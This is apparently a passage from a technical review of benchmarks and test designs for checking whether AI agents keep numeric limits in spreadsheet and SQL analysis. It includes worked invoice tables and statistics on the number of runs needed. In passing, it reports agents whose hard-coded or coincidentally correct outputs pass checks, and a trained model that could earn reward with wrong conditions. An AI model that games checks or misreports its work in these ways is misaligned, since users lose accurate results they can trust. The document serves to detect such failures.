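### Numeric limits and longer conversations

Zhu and Yuan report 91.4% retention for numeric limits, or about 15 failures in 175 probes, but their tables give 87.7%. Only the higher figure fits the total of 79 failures. With either figure, retention was about the same for numeric limits as for the other categories, which ranged in the paper's text from 88.6% for logical rules to 93.7% for remembered facts.

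In the example closest to a data filter, which falls under logical rules, a user tells GPT-5.4 never to recommend a product that costs more than $50. Eight turns later, the model recommends headphones and gives their price as $349, so it had the information it needed to apply the limit. Searching a product table with the condition `price <= 50` would have excluded the headphones, but here the limit depended on the model checking each price itself. According to Zhu and Yuan, lapses of this type, in which a number is part of a broader rule, make up 63% of the failures with logical rules.

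Length alone made little difference in the main test. Average retention was 90.9% at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12, with no steady decline in between. In a smaller test with 40 conversations, it did fall as they grew longer:

| Length of conversation | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek-v4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 turns | 54.0% | 96.0% | 100.0% |
| 20 turns | 47.5% | 92.5% | 100.0% |
| 30 turns | 40.0% | 87.5% | 97.5% |
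| 50 turns | 32.5% | 82.5% | 95.0% |

The turn-12 figures come from the full set of conversations and the others from the smaller set, so the first step in the decline may partly reflect different rules. The later questions are also deliberately more complex and invite answers that break the rule. For example, after a rule that every answer must have exactly three bullet points, the user asks for the pros and cons of several approaches. The decline could therefore come from the length of the conversation, the type of question or both, and the test has no neutral questions for comparison.

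Another test ran the six models other than Gemini for 50 turns with numeric, format and logical rules. The models followed 94.4% of the rules at turn 12, 95.8% at turn 30 and 90.3% at turn 50. At turn 50 they recalled every numeric rule but broke 5 of 24. All five required the model to count something in its own answer, such as the number of words, so these failures are no better a guide to data analysis than the results on word limits in single prompts.

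The type of rule may affect compliance more in long contexts than in short ones. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) found that agents tend to follow prohibitions less as the context grows, but keep following requirements to include something.

Limits can also change during a session. A user may start with invoices over $10,000 and later lower the threshold to $5,000, and an agent that keeps using $10,000 breaks the new limit. In 35 conversations where the user changed or withdrew a rule, the models followed the old rule only once. The risk is greater in harnesses that keep repeating a stored rule, such as those that use Structured State Anchoring, one of the remedies Zhu and Yuan tested.

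Neither StateTrack-Bench nor DriftBench covers sessions in which the harness shortens or summarises the history, where an agent is most likely to lose access to a limit. Both also tested models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which are older than the GPT-6 and Claude 5.5 models that Xu and colleagues tested on single requests.

### When the data change during the work

An agent can apply a limit correctly throughout a session and still report a wrong total if an earlier step altered the data. Suppose the agent reorganises the invoice table by customer and writes invoice G's amount as $2,500 instead of $25,000. The condition "over $10,000" now excludes G, and the total is $28,600. If the agent had instead changed invoice D's label from intercompany to external, the total would be $66,100, the same as if it had forgotten the exclusion. In both cases the query applies the condition the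 user asked for, so checking the result against the altered table finds no violations. Only a comparison with the original table reveals the error.

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured how much models alter documents when they edit them repeatedly. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, has 310 sets of real documents from 52 fields of work and uses pairs of edits that cancel each other out. For example, one set contains the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit. The model splits the ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one file in date order. A model that makes no mistakes ends up with the original ledger, so the researchers need no answer key.

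Each edit takes place in a new session with complete instructions, so the model has no earlier limit to remember. After each pair of edits, a program compares the document's contents with the original. It ignores harmless differences, such as 0.2 kg in place of 200 g in a recipe, but lowers the score sharply if 200 g has become 800 g. A full run has ten pairs, or 20 edits.

All 19 models damaged the documents. The three with the highest final scores were Gemini 3.1 Pro (80.9%), Claude Opus 4.6 (73.1%) and GPT-5.4 (71.5%), which lost about 25% on average. The average loss across all the models was about 50%. The scores measure weighted similarity, so a 25% loss doesn't mean that a quarter of the numbers are wrong.

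About 80% of the damage came from infrequent, large failures, in which a single pair of edits lowered the score by at least ten points. GPT-5.4 had at least one such failure in 55.2% of its runs, and in 13.9% it came in the first pair. A user who has watched an agent handle a ledger well several times therefore has little evidence about how it will handle the next edit.

Weaker models mostly lost content, while the strongest models mostly kept it but changed it. Counting the rows before and after an edit would catch a missing invoice but not one whose amount had changed. For a numeric filter, a changed amount matters most when it moves the row across the threshold.

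Scores were lower on larger documents. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4% on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9% on documents of about 10,000 tokens, which is only a little over 300 invoices at roughly 30 tokens per row. Related but unnecessary documents in the context also lowered scores somewhat. Removing them raised GPT-5.4's final score from 71.5% to 77.8%.

In the main test, the models had no tools and had to write out the whole document each time. Laban and colleagues expected that tools might help, because an agent can change one cell with a command and leave the rest alone. They gave four GPT models a simple harness for reading and writing files and running code. All four did worse with the tools, by 6 points on average, and GPT-5.4 fell from 71.5% to 68.3%. The models often rewrote the files by writing out the text themselves instead of using code.

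This result is weaker evidence against tools than it seems. The researchers call their harness basic, and they left out tasks that a short program can do, such as sorting a spreadsheet, because they wanted tasks that also require understanding the text. Much of data analysis consists of such tasks. Results also varied widely by field. In Python programming, 17 of the 19 models preserved the files almost perfectly, while earnings statements were among the fields where models did worse. Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the work as a controlled evaluation of how well information is preserved, aimed at developing better evaluation methods.

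This risk depends on how the agent handles the data. An agent that only reads from a database can write a wrong query, but it doesn't change the stored invoices. An agent that edits a workbook directly, or retypes a table's values into a new sheet, can change an amount before any filter runs.

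## What spreadsheet benchmarks measure and how to test adherence directly

Most spreadsheet benchmarks measure whether an agent's workbook or answer is correct as a whole. An agent can fail a task by breaking a numeric limit, misplacing a formula or leaving out a column, and the published score combines all of these failures.

### Comparing the finished workbook cell by cell

The original SpreadsheetBench, from 2024, has 912 tasks taken from online Excel forums. Each task consists of a starting workbook, an instruction and a correct final workbook. *Spreadsheet-RL* (Chi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses the same setup. A program compares the agent's workbook with the correct one only in the cell ranges the task concerns. The paper cites scores of 45.5% for ChatGPT Agent and 20.0% for Microsoft's Copilot, both for earlier versions of those products.

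Chi and colleagues also used this comparison to train a small Qwen model, rewarding it only when all the compared cells matched. Its score rose from 12.0% to 23.4%. As in text-to-SQL training, a wrong condition could earn the reward by coincidence, unless an extra check on the formulas caught it.

*SPREADSHEETBENCH 2* (2026) has 321 longer business tasks, which experts built from financial reports and company filings. The average workbook has 11.8 sheets, and the average task requires changes to 593.5 cells. Agents build financial models, complete templates, find and repair errors, or draw charts. The benchmark reports the share of target cells the agent got right and the share of tasks in which every cell of the workbook was right, including cells the agent should have left alone. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the eight models tested.

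| Kind of task | Tasks | Cells to change, average | Target cells right | Tasks fully right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial model | 100 | 1,164.5 | 89.7% | 34.0% |
| Repair of errors | 100 | 656.6 | 50.4% | 12.0% |
| Template | 97 | 65.7 | 92.0% | 52.6% |
| Chart | 24 | 88.3 | – | 62.5% (share of criteria met) |

Opus 4.6 scored 34.89% overall, GPT-5.2 26.79% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 23.68%. Newer models have since replaced all three.

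In financial modelling, Opus got about 90% of target cells right but completed only a third of the tasks. A single wrong cell among a thousand fails a task, so failure is weak evidence of whether the agent kept a limit. In one failed task, Opus used a textbook definition of book value per share, but its cell references didn't match the workbook's layout, and only 4.1% of the target cells were right.

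The repair tasks are more relevant to limits because the instructions don't say what or where the error is. Some of the errors, such as double counting and mismatched units, can also distort a filtered total. Opus corrected 40.3% of the target cells in tasks with double counting and 45.0% in tasks with mismatched units.

### Answers that must include every item and nothing else

*GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) grades agents' written answers about workbooks. Professionals in 13 fields wrote 70 requests, each about a single file. They also wrote 791 yes-or-no criteria for the answers, about 11 per request. The agent has up to an hour with the file. A model judge, which can open the same file, then checks the answer against the criteria.

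The benchmark uses strict scoring, so an attempt passes only if it meets every criterion. Each model makes five attempts at each request, and its score is

score = (1/70) · Σ (passing attempts at request i / scored attempts at request i)

Google's Gemini 4 Argon scores highest, at 38.3%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 30.3% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 29.1%. The median of the 20 model configurations is 19.3%. With only 70 requests, the standard error of the top score could be as large as 5.8 percentage points.

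Even infrequent mistakes can produce a strict score this low. An agent that met each of 11 criteria 92% of the time would pass 40% of its attempts if failures were independent. The requests are also harder than usual by design, because each author started from a kind of work in which AI models had failed.

In 39 of the 70 requests, the answer is a list that must include every correct item and no others, so the criteria require both full recall and full precision. One request asks for "tenancies with discounts ending or actionable breaks". Nine tenancies qualify, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 listed only the six whose discounts were ending and missed the three that qualify only because the tenant can end the lease early. Its precision was 6/6, but its recall was 6/9.

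The three missing tenancies are on a separate sheet of break clauses, where an Excel filter hides one of them. The agent may have ignored the second half of the "or" condition, or it may have tried to apply it but failed to find the data. Either would produce the same answer. GPT-6 Astra made a similar mistake on a medical data file when it correctly listed three of the eight codes for housebound patients but missed the other five.

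According to Garre and colleagues, 50 of the 70 requests involve filters, dates, thresholds or other rules. Some criteria test a limit directly, for example by forbidding the agent to count a lease break whose notice deadline has passed. But the paper gives no separate score for these requests or criteria. The overall share of criteria met would not tell us much about adherence, since a blank answer would meet 263 of the 791 criteria, which forbid a mistake or apply only if the answer contains a certain item.

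### Grading how the workbook reaches its number

A benchmark can also grade the formulas. Yen, Poeltl and colleagues (2026), in *MBABench*, have agents build complete financial workbooks, using tasks from modelling competitions and a training course. The rubric has three parts:

| Part | Examples of what the judge checks |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | final calculations, starting values, plus and minus signs, completeness |
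| Formula | cell ranges, hard-coded values, readable logic, handling of errors |
| Format | layout, colours, alignment, number notation |

The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, receives the agent's workbook and a reference solution, then marks each criterion as passed or failed. The weighted results give a score out of 100. Agents built on Claude Fable 5 lead, with Claude Cowork in first place, and agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol follow closely. Scores fall on harder tasks, with the best average dropping from 92.4 on easy tasks to 72.6 on those rated medium-hard.

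Yen and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with 408 verdicts by finance experts and found an accuracy of 0.92, or about 33 disagreements. Balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's accuracy on passes and on failures, was lower at 0.88, so the judge was less reliable on whichever verdict was rarer. In the 12 attempts that the paper shows in detail, the judge and the experts disagreed three times about the final calculations, the criterion that a wrong filter would most directly affect.

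Formulas need checking because a wrong one can still produce the right number. In one case, an agent had to add up a company's earnings over four quarters, for each quarter. The range in its formula was off by one quarter, but the result still matched the expected number because earnings in neighbouring quarters were close. The judge failed the attempt and noted that the answers were "coincidentally unaffected", whereas a comparison of final numbers would have passed it.

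In another attempt, the agent ran a trading simulation of more than 1,000 rows outside Excel and pasted in the results. The numbers were right but hard-coded, so they would not update if a user later changed a threshold.

The successor benchmark, *MBABench-2.0* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026), is stricter. It has 101 new tasks and 129 criteria, of which 105 to 126 apply to any one task. To pass a task, an agent must answer every numerical question correctly and break at most eight of the other criteria, with a lower cap for each level of importance. The top agent, GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex, passes 16% of the tasks.

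Experts checked 1,152 of the new judge's verdicts and found 96.4% correct. The judge reported a violation in 1.8% of the cases where there was none, but it missed 11.1% of the real violations. Poeltl and colleagues therefore treat the pass rate as an upper bound on the share of acceptable workbooks.

The paper also attributes 44% of the wrong calculations to misread instructions, which led, for example, to paying a full monthly salary twice a month. Another 11% came from errors in building the model. In one of these, an agent modelled 45 quarterly loan payments instead of 46, leaving out the last one. That error wrongly omitted a row at the edge of a date range, but the paper doesn't count how many of the errors concern limits.

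### What the scores hide

An agent that fails a task may still have followed every limit in it. One task in MBABench-2.0 requires a daily financial model over ten years and includes 130 questions about the results. Only Claude Fable 5.1 in Cowork answered all 130 correctly, but it still failed the task, partly because it had hard-coded the dates and the ten-year horizon. Hard-coding is a fault in a reusable model, but the agent had followed the horizon specified in the task.

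Partial scores, by contrast, can overstate an agent's performance. On MBABench-2.0, an agent that returned the input workbook unchanged would score about 50%, because many criteria concern structure and format. Judges can also pass poor work. *RubricCraft* (2026) tested grading by written criteria on SpreadsheetBench 2. Among outputs with fewer than half of the target cells right, the paper's own method passed 26.0% and a simpler method passed 33.7%.

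An agent can also get the right number from a wrong condition. SpreadsheetBench 2 compares each result with only one correct workbook, so even a perfect score may not show whether the agent wrote "over" or "at least".

### Finance benchmarks that score a threshold

Several finance benchmarks from 2026 include limits, but usually as a small part of a larger grade. In *FinEvo-Bench* (2026), 5 of the 100 points for analysing financial statements depend on calculating three measures and interpreting them with "the defined thresholds". *FrontierFinance* (2026) is stricter about periods and gives zero to an answer that uses the wrong fiscal year or mixes periods. The same rule gives zero for using the wrong company filing, so a zero does not necessarily mean the agent made a date error.

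*DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) tests whether an agent applies a numeric limit to an action. A supervisor asks an accounts-payable agent to register a payment of 86,400 and approve it "if it is within my limit". An older policy table sets the limit at 100,000, but a later notice lowers it to 50,000, so the agent should register the payment and leave the approval to the finance manager. A log of its actions shows whether it did, so no judge has to interpret its wording. Two versions of the task use the same wording for the request, so the effect of the limit can be separated from the effect of the phrasing. But the test covers only a single payment, and the agent has to look up the limit because the user does not state it.

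In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a model builds an agent that screens supplier invoices. The benchmark tests the agent on 60 invoices and scores overall accuracy and recall of the faulty invoices separately. Missing a faulty invoice doesn't necessarily mean the model failed to follow a limit, because the model isn't given the rule and has to learn it by asking a stakeholder.

*AIDABench* (2026) comes closest to scoring filters in spreadsheets. Its grader first checks the structure of the agent's file and then compares the contents with a reference file. Finally, it identifies constraints in the instruction, such as filters, sorting or a limit on the number of results, and uses up to five tool calls to check them. On large sheets, it compares only a sample of the contents, so it could miss a single wrongly kept invoice unless the final check finds it.

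*Back to the Future* (2026) excludes filtering, which it classes with operations that mainly control what a user sees. The exclusion applies to Excel's filter feature, which appeared in 3.91% of the workbooks in one collection of company files, while formulas appeared in 58.09%. Formulas can also contain filter conditions, but the benchmark has no separate category for these conditions.

As of November 2026, no published benchmark appears to isolate numeric constraints in spreadsheet work. A larger general benchmark would not necessarily fill this gap. *A Taxonomy and Taxonomy-Guided Benchmark Reduction for Spreadsheet Tasks* (2026) points out that a few task types dominate, so a benchmark with many tasks can still cover the others poorly.

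SpecBridge has matched requests for cutoffs, but it uses SQL rather than spreadsheets. *SemVerBench* (2026) isolates comparisons in the rules that specify which versions of other packages a software package accepts. In one such system, ">1" means version 2.0.0 or later, but models often treated it as anything after 1.0.0 and so accepted version 1.0.5. Giving the models the rule corrected the error, which suggests that they had misunderstood the notation but could make the comparison. A spreadsheet test should also distinguish misunderstood notation from failed comparisons.

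### Test databases that expose near-miss queries

In 2020, Zhong and colleagues developed a method for building such a test. They used altered queries to measure how often a wrong query passes on a single database, and they showed how to construct data that exposes the error.

A program fills databases with random values, mixed with numbers from the correct query and numbers close to them. It runs the correct query and altered versions of it, called near misses, on each database. It keeps a database only if that database exposes a near miss that no previously kept database exposed. To expose every near miss around a condition such as "34 or over", the data must include people younger than 34, exactly 34 and older.

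With 1,000 random databases, less than 1% of the near misses went undetected, and some of those were correct. For example, a group always has at least one row, so "more than 1" and "not equal to 1" select the same groups. Zhong and colleagues also checked by hand 100 generated queries on which their method and the official metric of the Spider benchmark disagreed, and their method was right every time.

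The official Spider metric did not check constants, so a query with a threshold of 5 could pass even if the threshold in the question was 10,000. To make the comparison fair, Zhong and colleagues substituted the correct constants into each generated query. Their accuracy figures for 21 submitted models therefore do not measure whether the models used the right thresholds, although the test databases can detect wrong thresholds.

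Later work looks for the differences more systematically. *SpotIt* (2025) uses formal verification to check mathematically whether two queries are equivalent. One BIRD question is how many male patients had tests between 1995 and 1997, later received a certain diagnosis and did not stay in hospital. The reference query and a generated query both return 2 on BIRD's database, although they are not equivalent. Zhu, Choi and colleagues used the same idea when they exposed undeserved training rewards by searching for small databases on which two queries return different results.

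A difference between two queries does not show which one is wrong. On another BIRD question, all ten systems that *SpotIt* tested disagreed with the reference, but the reference was faulty. *FinAutoRubric* (2026) also reports errors in the criteria experts wrote for 3 of 45 finance questions. A direct test therefore needs limits simple enough for its designers to be certain of the right answer.

### A direct test with the invoice table

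The original invoice table would make a poor test because it can't show when an agent has used a threshold of $10,200, and because two different selections of its rows can have the same total. The version below adds rows H and I, with amounts close to the threshold, and slightly changes most of the other amounts.

| Invoice | Amount | Quarter | Customer | Should count | Error it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
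| A | $9,801.00 | Q3 | external | no | threshold missing |
| H | $9,999.99 | Q3 | external | no | threshold slightly too low |
| B | $10,000.00 | Q3 | external | no | "at least" instead of "over" |
| I | $10,000.01 | Q3 | external | yes | threshold slightly too high |
| C | $10,402.00 | Q3 | external | yes | threshold much too high |
| D | $12,504.00 | Q3 | intercompany | no | exclusion missing |
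| E | $15,008.00 | Q2 | external | no | quarter missing |
| F | $18,216.00 | Q3 | external | yes | unnecessary filter |
| G | $25,032.00 | Q3 | external | yes | unnecessary filter |

Each invoice that should not count fails exactly one of the three filters. An intercompany invoice from Q2 would be less useful, because the intercompany exclusion would remove it even if the agent failed to apply the quarter filter.

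The correct total is now $63,650.01. Apart from the three invoices at the threshold, the dollar amounts end in 01, 02, 04, 08, 16 and 32. Every combination of these endings has a different sum, so each of the 512 possible selections has its own total. Suppose the agent returns $76,154.01. The dollar ending 54 can only come from 02 + 04 + 16 + 32, so the agent included C, D, F and G. The remaining $10,000.01 is invoice I. The agent's error was failing to apply the intercompany exclusion.

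This decoding works only if the agent counts each invoice at most once and adds correctly. The test should also record the query and the rows it selected, so that an arithmetic error is not mistaken for a broken limit.

**Pairs of requests.** The agent receives the same request several times, each time in a new session and with only the limit changed.

| Limit in the request | Right answer |
|---|---|
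| over $10,000 | $63,650.01 |
| $10,000 or more | $73,650.01 |
| over $20,000 | $25,032.00 |
| over $50,000 | none |

An agent that ignores the user's number will give the same answer to "over $10,000" and "over $20,000". An agent that confuses "over" with "or more" will pass that comparison but give the same answer to "over $10,000" and "$10,000 or more", even when the table has a row at exactly $10,000. For a full test, a program should generate a new table for each threshold, with rows one cent below it, exactly at it and one cent above it. Some thresholds should be unusual numbers, such as $12,350, because a model may be more likely to replace them with round ones.

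Requests that can be read in more than one way need a separate score. If the user gives "$10,000 as the cutoff", totals of $63,650.01 and $73,650.01 are both acceptable, depending on whether amounts of exactly $10,000 count, and the score should depend on whether the agent mentions that choice. Ties can also allow more than one right answer, so a test that asks for "the three largest invoices" should not have a tie for third place unless it is meant to test how the agent handles ties.

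**No matching rows.** The right answer to the $50,000 request is that there are no such invoices, so an agent that returns an amount has loosened a filter. A second version of the table should include an external Q3 invoice for $50,000.01, because an agent that reports "none" for both tables has not shown that it can apply the limit. Another version could label the quarter "FY26-Q3", so that an agent that searches for "Q3 2026" wrongly finds nothing and has to fix its query. The instructions should state that the labels follow calendar quarters, so that there is only one correct fix.

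**A limit from earlier in the session.** The user excludes intercompany invoices in the first message, makes 20 unrelated requests and then asks for the Q3 total over $10,000. In a matched session, the user repeats the exclusion in the final request. If the agent leaves out D only when the user repeats the exclusion, the early instruction has lost its effect. A forked test can then show whether the agent still recalls it. The tables must be in their original state before the final request, or the result could reflect an earlier edit.

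**Separate scores for the two kinds of row error.** With p as the requested condition and q as the condition that took effect, the rates for one run are

wrongly kept = (rows that satisfy q but not p) / (rows that do not satisfy p)

wrongly omitted = (rows that satisfy p but not q) / (rows that satisfy p)

The test table has four invoices that should count and five that should not. If the agent uses "at least $10,000", it wrongly keeps 1 of the 5 invalid invoices and omits none of the valid ones. If it uses "over $12,000", it keeps no invalid invoices but omits 2 of the 4 valid ones (I and C). These rates depend on how many difficult rows the designer includes, so a report should also give the share of runs with any row error. Runs that end without an answer belong in a separate column. Garre and colleagues exclude attempts that time out from the score, which could inflate the score of an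 agent that often fails to finish.

One version of the table should be large enough for a row cap to change the total. Agents in production often add a cap such as LIMIT 10000 to their queries as a safeguard, and *Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems* recommends that graders accept caps of 1,000 rows or more. If 12,000 invoices qualify and the agent sums a list capped at 10,000, the total silently omits 2,000 of them.

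### Checking the test itself

A fault in the test can hide violations. In *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, an agent that widened its search originally received the fifty records most likely to comply with the rules, because of the order in which the test database stored its contacts, and this hid the agent's mistake. The researchers found the problem only by auditing the test for ways it might hide such mistakes, and they discarded 45 runs. They later discovered that a summary had left out one of the scored rules and showed zeros for a breach that had occurred in 17 of 20 runs.

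Before testing any agent, the designer can use the near-miss queries to check the scoring. It must report each known error, such as "at least" for "over" or a missing quarter, and it must pass a correct query. *SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark of constraints in long conversations, similarly screens its constraints, keeping only those that its judges found satisfiable, non-trivial and non-subjective in at least 70% of 100 trial tasks.

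### How many runs a claim needs

Suppose an agent breaks a limit with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no violation in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 runs without a violation, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is 0.99%, close to the 1% given by the approximation 3/n, where n is the number of runs. An agent with a true violation rate of 1% would still complete 300 runs without a violation about 5% of the time, so the result does not show that the agent never breaks a limit. At that rate, a company that made 10,000 such requests a month could expect 100 wrong results.

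| Claim: violation rate is below | Runs needed with no violation |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A single violation in 300 runs raises the bound to about 1.6%, and bringing it back down to 1% would take 473 runs with only one violation. After five clean attempts, the number that GDP.xlsx allows per request, the true violation rate could still be as high as 45%.

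The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. Models tend to repeat the same failure on the same prompt, so 300 runs of one request support a claim about that request only. If a test runs 30 requests ten times each, and the agent either keeps the limit in all ten runs of a request or breaks it in all ten, the test has only 30 independent results and the bound is 9.5%. Three hundred different requests, with different tables and wordings, are much better evidence. Even then, the bound applies only to the mix of requests in the test. If the 300 requests are divided equally among five kinds of limit, each kind has 60 runs and a bound of about 5%.

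Comparing two conditions, such as short and long sessions, requires a different calculation. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), which measures how often agents break rules in simulated work, compares matched tasks that differ in only one condition. It applies an exact McNemar test, which uses only the pairs with different outcomes. Suppose an agent handles the same 100 invoice requests in both a short and a long session. It breaks the limit only in the long session for nine requests and only in the short session for one, and the outcome is the same for the other 90. If session length made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time.

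*Unfinished-Bench* computes its confidence intervals with a bootstrap, repeatedly drawing new samples from its 97 scenarios, which keeps related runs together. The bootstrap cannot replace the upper bound when an agent has no violations, because every new sample would also contain none and the interval would run from 0% to 0%.

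## How to check whether a finished analysis kept to the limits

A user needs only the limits to test which rows belong in a result. This is useful because users usually have one result and no answer key, while a benchmark designer knows the right answer in advance and can run an agent hundreds of times.

The table lists five checks, roughly from least to most effort, and what each would find in the original seven invoices. The correct total for those invoices is $53,600.

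| Fault | Test the returned rows | Search the excluded rows | Read the condition | Raise the threshold to $20,000 | Recalculate separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| intercompany exclusion missing | found | missed | found | missed | found |
| threshold of $15,000 | missed | found | found | missed | found |
| cutoff includes $10,000 | found | missed | found | missed | found |
| threshold of $10,200 | missed | missed | found | missed | missed |
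| hard-coded total of $53,600 | missed | missed | found | found | missed |

All five faults here are visible in the condition, but a reader can miss them. A query can also look right even though the software applies a different condition from the one written.

### Testing the rows behind the total

The user first needs the invoice numbers behind the total. Code can then look up each one in the original table and list any that break a limit:

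```
SELECT invoice FROM invoices
WHERE invoice IN ('C', 'D', 'F', 'G')
  AND (amount > 10000 AND quarter = 'Q3'
       AND customer = 'external') IS NOT TRUE;
```

This returns D, so the agent dropped the intercompany exclusion. Using IS NOT TRUE instead of a plain NOT makes the check also list any otherwise valid invoice with a blank customer field.

The code should also confirm that no invoice is listed twice and that the listed amounts add up to the reported total. Otherwise the list could be right while the total counts invoice G twice. Taking the amounts from the original table also catches values that the agent changed.

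If the agent used a threshold of $15,000, it lists F and G, and both pass. To find the missing invoice C, the code has to search the excluded rows for any that meet the condition. This requires the whole table, but people who check by eye may look at only a sample. If an agent wrongly excluded one invoice among 1,000, a random sample of 50 would include it 5% of the time. Sorting the excluded invoices by amount and reading those nearest the limit is better at catching a wrong threshold, but not a wrong date.

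A reconciliation covers both directions. It starts from the total of the whole table and subtracts what each filter removes.

| Filter | Invoices removed | Amount removed | Amount left |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | – | $100,900 |
| Q3 only | E | $15,000 | $85,900 |
| over $10,000 | A, B | $19,800 | $66,100 |
| no intercompany | D | $12,500 | $53,600 |

If the agent dropped a filter, its line is missing or removes nothing.

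These checks cover only the data at hand. *Verifying Text-to-SQL Queries under Changing Business Semantics* (2026) tests models on metrics whose definitions have changed, such as which order statuses count. In half of its 20 test families with a real change, the old and new definitions give the same result on the current data. The researchers ran the queries on 374 generated ledgers per family to tell right ones from wrong ones. A user can run a smaller version of this test by adding invoices close to the limit to a copy of the table.

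### Reading the condition with ordinary code

The agent in *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* has coded checks that compare each query and its result with the company's definition of the metric. The checks rejected none of 140 correct queries, though with that many trials the true rate of false alarms could still be about 2%. But of the answers that passed, 14 of 86 were wrong in one set of questions and 8 of 24 in another. The data are synthetic and the benchmark has a single author, but it is plausible that the checks pass wrong answers more often than they reject correct ones, since a query can include every required filter and still be wrong in some other way.

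*PV-SQL* (Tian and Zhang, 2026) derives the requirements from the user's question instead. The model first runs up to five small trial queries to learn how the database stores values, such as "CA" for California. A program then scans the question for ten types of set phrase. "Top 3" requires ORDER BY and LIMIT 3, "unique" requires DISTINCT or GROUP BY, and "at least" requires a comparison operator in WHERE or HAVING. After the model writes the query, the program checks it for each required element. If one is missing, the harness returns the query to the model, up to five times, with a message that names the problem.

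In the paper's main example, a user wants the top three product categories by percentage of orders from California customers "that were shipped late in 2023". The first query left out both the limit of three and the year. The program flagged both omissions, and the revised query passed. For the year, though, the check required only that "2023" appear in the query. The revised query takes the year from the order date, so if the user meant the year of shipping, it wrongly drops an order placed in December 2022 and shipped late in January 2023.

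The published rules would check little of the invoice request. The word "total" would require a SUM, but the comparison phrases include "more than" and "exceeds", not "over", and no rule covers "excluding". Even if the user wrote "more than $10,000", the rule as described requires a suitable operator but doesn't mention the number, so `amount > 15000` could pass.

With GPT-4o, PV-SQL answered 65.12% of BIRD questions correctly, compared with 61.80% without the checks and repairs. When Tian and Zhang had the model derive and check the requirements itself, accuracy was 59.13%, lower than with no checking. The coded rules rarely raise false alarms, since 99.39% of the reference queries satisfy them. To see how much a longer list of rules could help, Tian and Zhang reran the failed questions with perfect requirements taken from the reference queries. This corrected 15.7% of them. These are overall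 results, and the paper has no separate figure for numeric conditions.

*DeepEye-SQL* (2025) also uses a chain of coded checks, on the grounds that models tend to confirm their own errors. When a result is empty, one check calls for the constraints to be re-evaluated, which can loosen a filter just as other repairs of empty results can.

### Moving the threshold

Even without knowing the right total, a user can predict how it should respond to a different threshold. Software testers call this metamorphic testing. As *ReliabilityBench* (2026) explains, it verifies relationships between inputs and outputs, not whether any single output is correct. If R(t) is the set of rows returned for "over t", then

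R(s) ⊆ R(t) whenever s > t

Raising the threshold can remove rows but never add any. The table shows how this exposes a hard-coded total.

| Threshold | Invoices | Total from a working formula | Hard-coded total |
|---|---|---|---|
| over $5,000 | A, B, C, F, G | $73,400 | $53,600 |
| over $10,000 | C, F, G | $53,600 | $53,600 |
| over $20,000 | G | $25,000 | $53,600 |

The user has to move the threshold past at least one invoice amount, or even a correct total will stay the same. The user should also change the number in the agent's own query or in the workbook's threshold cell. If the user instead asks the agent for invoices over $20,000, the agent may write a new query, and the user will learn nothing about the old one.

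Lowering the limit by one cent can test whether the agent used the right comparison operator. Changing "over $10,000" to "over $9,999.99" should add invoice B and raise the total by $10,000. If the agent used "at least" instead of "over", B was already included and the total stays the same.

Without the intercompany exclusion, raising the threshold to $20,000 still lowers the total, from $66,100 to $25,000, as it should, so that test doesn't reveal the fault. Removing the exclusion is a better test. If the exclusion works, it keeps out invoice D, so removing it should raise the total from $53,600 to $66,100. If the total stays the same, either no intercompany invoice met the other conditions or the filter had no effect. This test also reveals a filter that is in the query but that other software discards.

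These comparisons are safer with rows than with totals. If the limit is on days overdue and the table includes credit notes with negative amounts, a stricter limit could remove a credit note and correctly raise the total.

*SQLMorph* (2026) lists how the returned rows should change for many edits to a query. For example, deleting one of several conditions should add rows, and so should removing the whole WHERE clause. But it describes changing > to >= as making the boundary stricter, when the change loosens it. A test that used this relation would flag correct queries. *Input Relation Prompting for Metamorphic Testing on Query-Based Systems* (2026) uses prompts to help identify the relations, so its method could also lead to correct queries being flagged if nobody checks the direction of each one.

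### Calculating the answer by a separate route

A separate calculation should start from the original table and the user's own words, because one that reuses the agent's cleaned table or filter condition will repeat any error in them. For the invoices, a spreadsheet formula such as SUMIFS with three conditions is enough. The user should compare the selected rows as well as the totals.

*DPC* (Li, Ou and colleagues, 2026) automates this to choose between several SQL queries for the same question. In the main tests, a model writes five queries. The harness runs them on the real database, groups those that return the same result, and takes one query from each of the two largest groups. In one call, the model picks out the tables and columns that these two queries need. In another, it invents a few rows of data, and it tries again if both queries return the same result on them. The model then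 writes a Python program to answer the user's question on the invented rows, and the harness keeps the SQL query whose result is closer to the program's.

To measure closeness, the harness pairs the SQL rows with the Python rows so that as many values as possible match. It counts matches, extra values and missing values, and from these computes precision P and recall R. The score is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

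Suppose three of the five queries have `amount >= 10000` and two have `amount > 10000`. To tell them apart, the model would need to invent an invoice for exactly $10,000. If the Python program leaves that invoice out, as "over" requires, the system selects `amount > 10000` even though fewer queries used it. But if the user gave "$10,000 as the cutoff", which could mean either, the program applies one reading and the system never tells the user there was a choice.

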